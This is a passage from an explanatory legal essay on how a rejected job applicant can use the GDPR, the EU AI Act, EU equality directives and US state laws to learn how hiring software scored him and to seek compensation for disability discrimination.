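Data protection law may get him that number before he sues. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient, and she asked how the rating was reached. According to the CJEU's summary of the resulting ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

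A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

Ideally, the reply would tell the analyst that he scored 66, that the cut-off was 70 and that he would have scored 78 without the gap. He can demand this explanation only if the decision was automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, so Article 22 may still apply when a recruiter approves whatever the software recommends. If she actually weighed the score against other things, he probably has no right to this explanation.

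The reply would also be about him alone. Kelly-Lyth points out that data protection rights are highly individual and do not supply comparisons with other people. The reply may also come too late, because a company has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex, but a rejected applicant in Germany normally has two months from the rejection to claim compensation in writing. He should make both requests on the same day.

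### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The AI Act classifies software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. The supplier must examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet EU accessibility requirements. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants it is using the system. The employer must also inform workers' representatives before using such a system at work.

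None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them for hiring software to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Tools already on the market on the new date will largely be exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

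Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. According to Agent Liability EU's compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right covers decisions in which a human took part. It could therefore fill the gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR. It is unclear whether people can use the right yet. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns "high-risk" systems, and the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant would reply that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too, but did not.

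The same amendments widened the exception for bias testing, so employers as well as suppliers may now process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under the same safeguards. This greatly weakens an employer's argument that it had no lawful way to check how its tool treats disabled people.

All this gives the analyst information but no compensation. He can complain to the authority that supervises compliance with the AI Act, and it can fine the company. He still needs the national law that implements the Directive to get compensation, and missing logs or an untested model could help him raise a presumption of discrimination under that law.

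### Equality bodies and platform workers

An equality body can investigate patterns that no single applicant can see. Two EU directives of 2024, which member states had to implement by 19 June 2026, set minimum standards for these bodies. Directive 2024/1499, which covers disability at work, requires them to be independent and have adequate resources. They must be able to take part in court cases and open inquiries, with effective rights to the information needed to establish whether discrimination occurred.

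Member states can choose whether an equality body takes part in court cases by suing for victims, supporting them or suing in its own name. In a country that chose only support, a complainant or another organisation would have to bring a case like *Feryn*.

Support from an equality body can be enough to secure a settlement. Mezei and Träger describe a British courier who challenged Uber Eats, alleging race discrimination, after its facial recognition checks repeatedly locked him out. Britain's equality body backed him, and the case settled with compensation in 2024. A disabled courier whose face the software failed to recognise would have much the same problem proving discrimination.

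The AI Act also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents created under it, but there may be few to obtain until suppliers have to write them.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, gives platform workers formal rights that an accounts analyst applying for an ordinary office job does not have. It requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their automated systems, including to people applying for platform work, and to explain decisions such as the suspension of an account. It bars platforms from using personal data to infer a disability. Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if confidential, in disputes about the rights the Directive creates.

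### State laws in the United States

Several American states have begun to deal with the evidence problem, in different ways.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. An applicant has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the data should still exist when a complaint is made. The regulations also make an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. They do not require employers to give notice that they use these systems, but separate privacy rules will require larger businesses to do so from January 2027, and to provide information about the systems' logic on request.

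Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and has made failure to give notice of its use a civil rights violation in itself. The ban covers recruitment, but the statute requires notice to "an employee", so it is unclear whether employers must also notify applicants. An older Illinois law requires consent before AI analyses a video interview and lets applicants have the recording deleted. An applicant who suspects discrimination has reason not to request deletion, because the recording may be the best evidence.

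Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. An employer will have to tell applicants when an automated tool materially influences a decision and, after a rejection, explain the tool's role. Applicants will be able to correct wrong data and ask for human review. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant who gets no explanation cannot sue under it to obtain one.

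New Jersey took the opposite approach. Rules adopted in December 2025 confirm that applicants can bring claims under the state's discrimination law over the disparate impact of automated hiring tools, but they do not give applicants a general right to learn that software scored them.

The federal government has tried to stop some of these laws. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's by name. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's original law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The California and New Jersey rules are also harder to challenge than a separate AI statute, because they interpret discrimination laws that apply to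 employers whether or not they use software.

### What a successful claim is worth

Suppose the analyst wins against an employer with 400 staff. In the United States, he can recover lost pay, and the court can order the company to hire him. If his claim also allows compensatory and punitive damages, federal law caps their total at $200,000 for a company of that size. The cap is $50,000 for the smallest employers the ADA covers and $300,000 for those with more than 500 staff. California's discrimination law has no such cap.

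The Directive requires sanctions to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and leaves the details to member states. In Germany the analyst could not obtain the job. If he would not have been hired even without discrimination, his compensation for the injury is limited to three months' pay, or €12,000 on a salary of €4,000 a month. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a sex discrimination case, the CJEU accepted a limit of this kind but held that the employer must prove that the applicant would have been rejected anyway, which will be difficult for an employer that cannot explain its ranking.

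Legal costs may determine whether a claimant sues. A claimant who wins under the ADA can usually recover lawyer's fees from the employer. In a German labour court of first instance, each side pays its own lawyer whoever wins.
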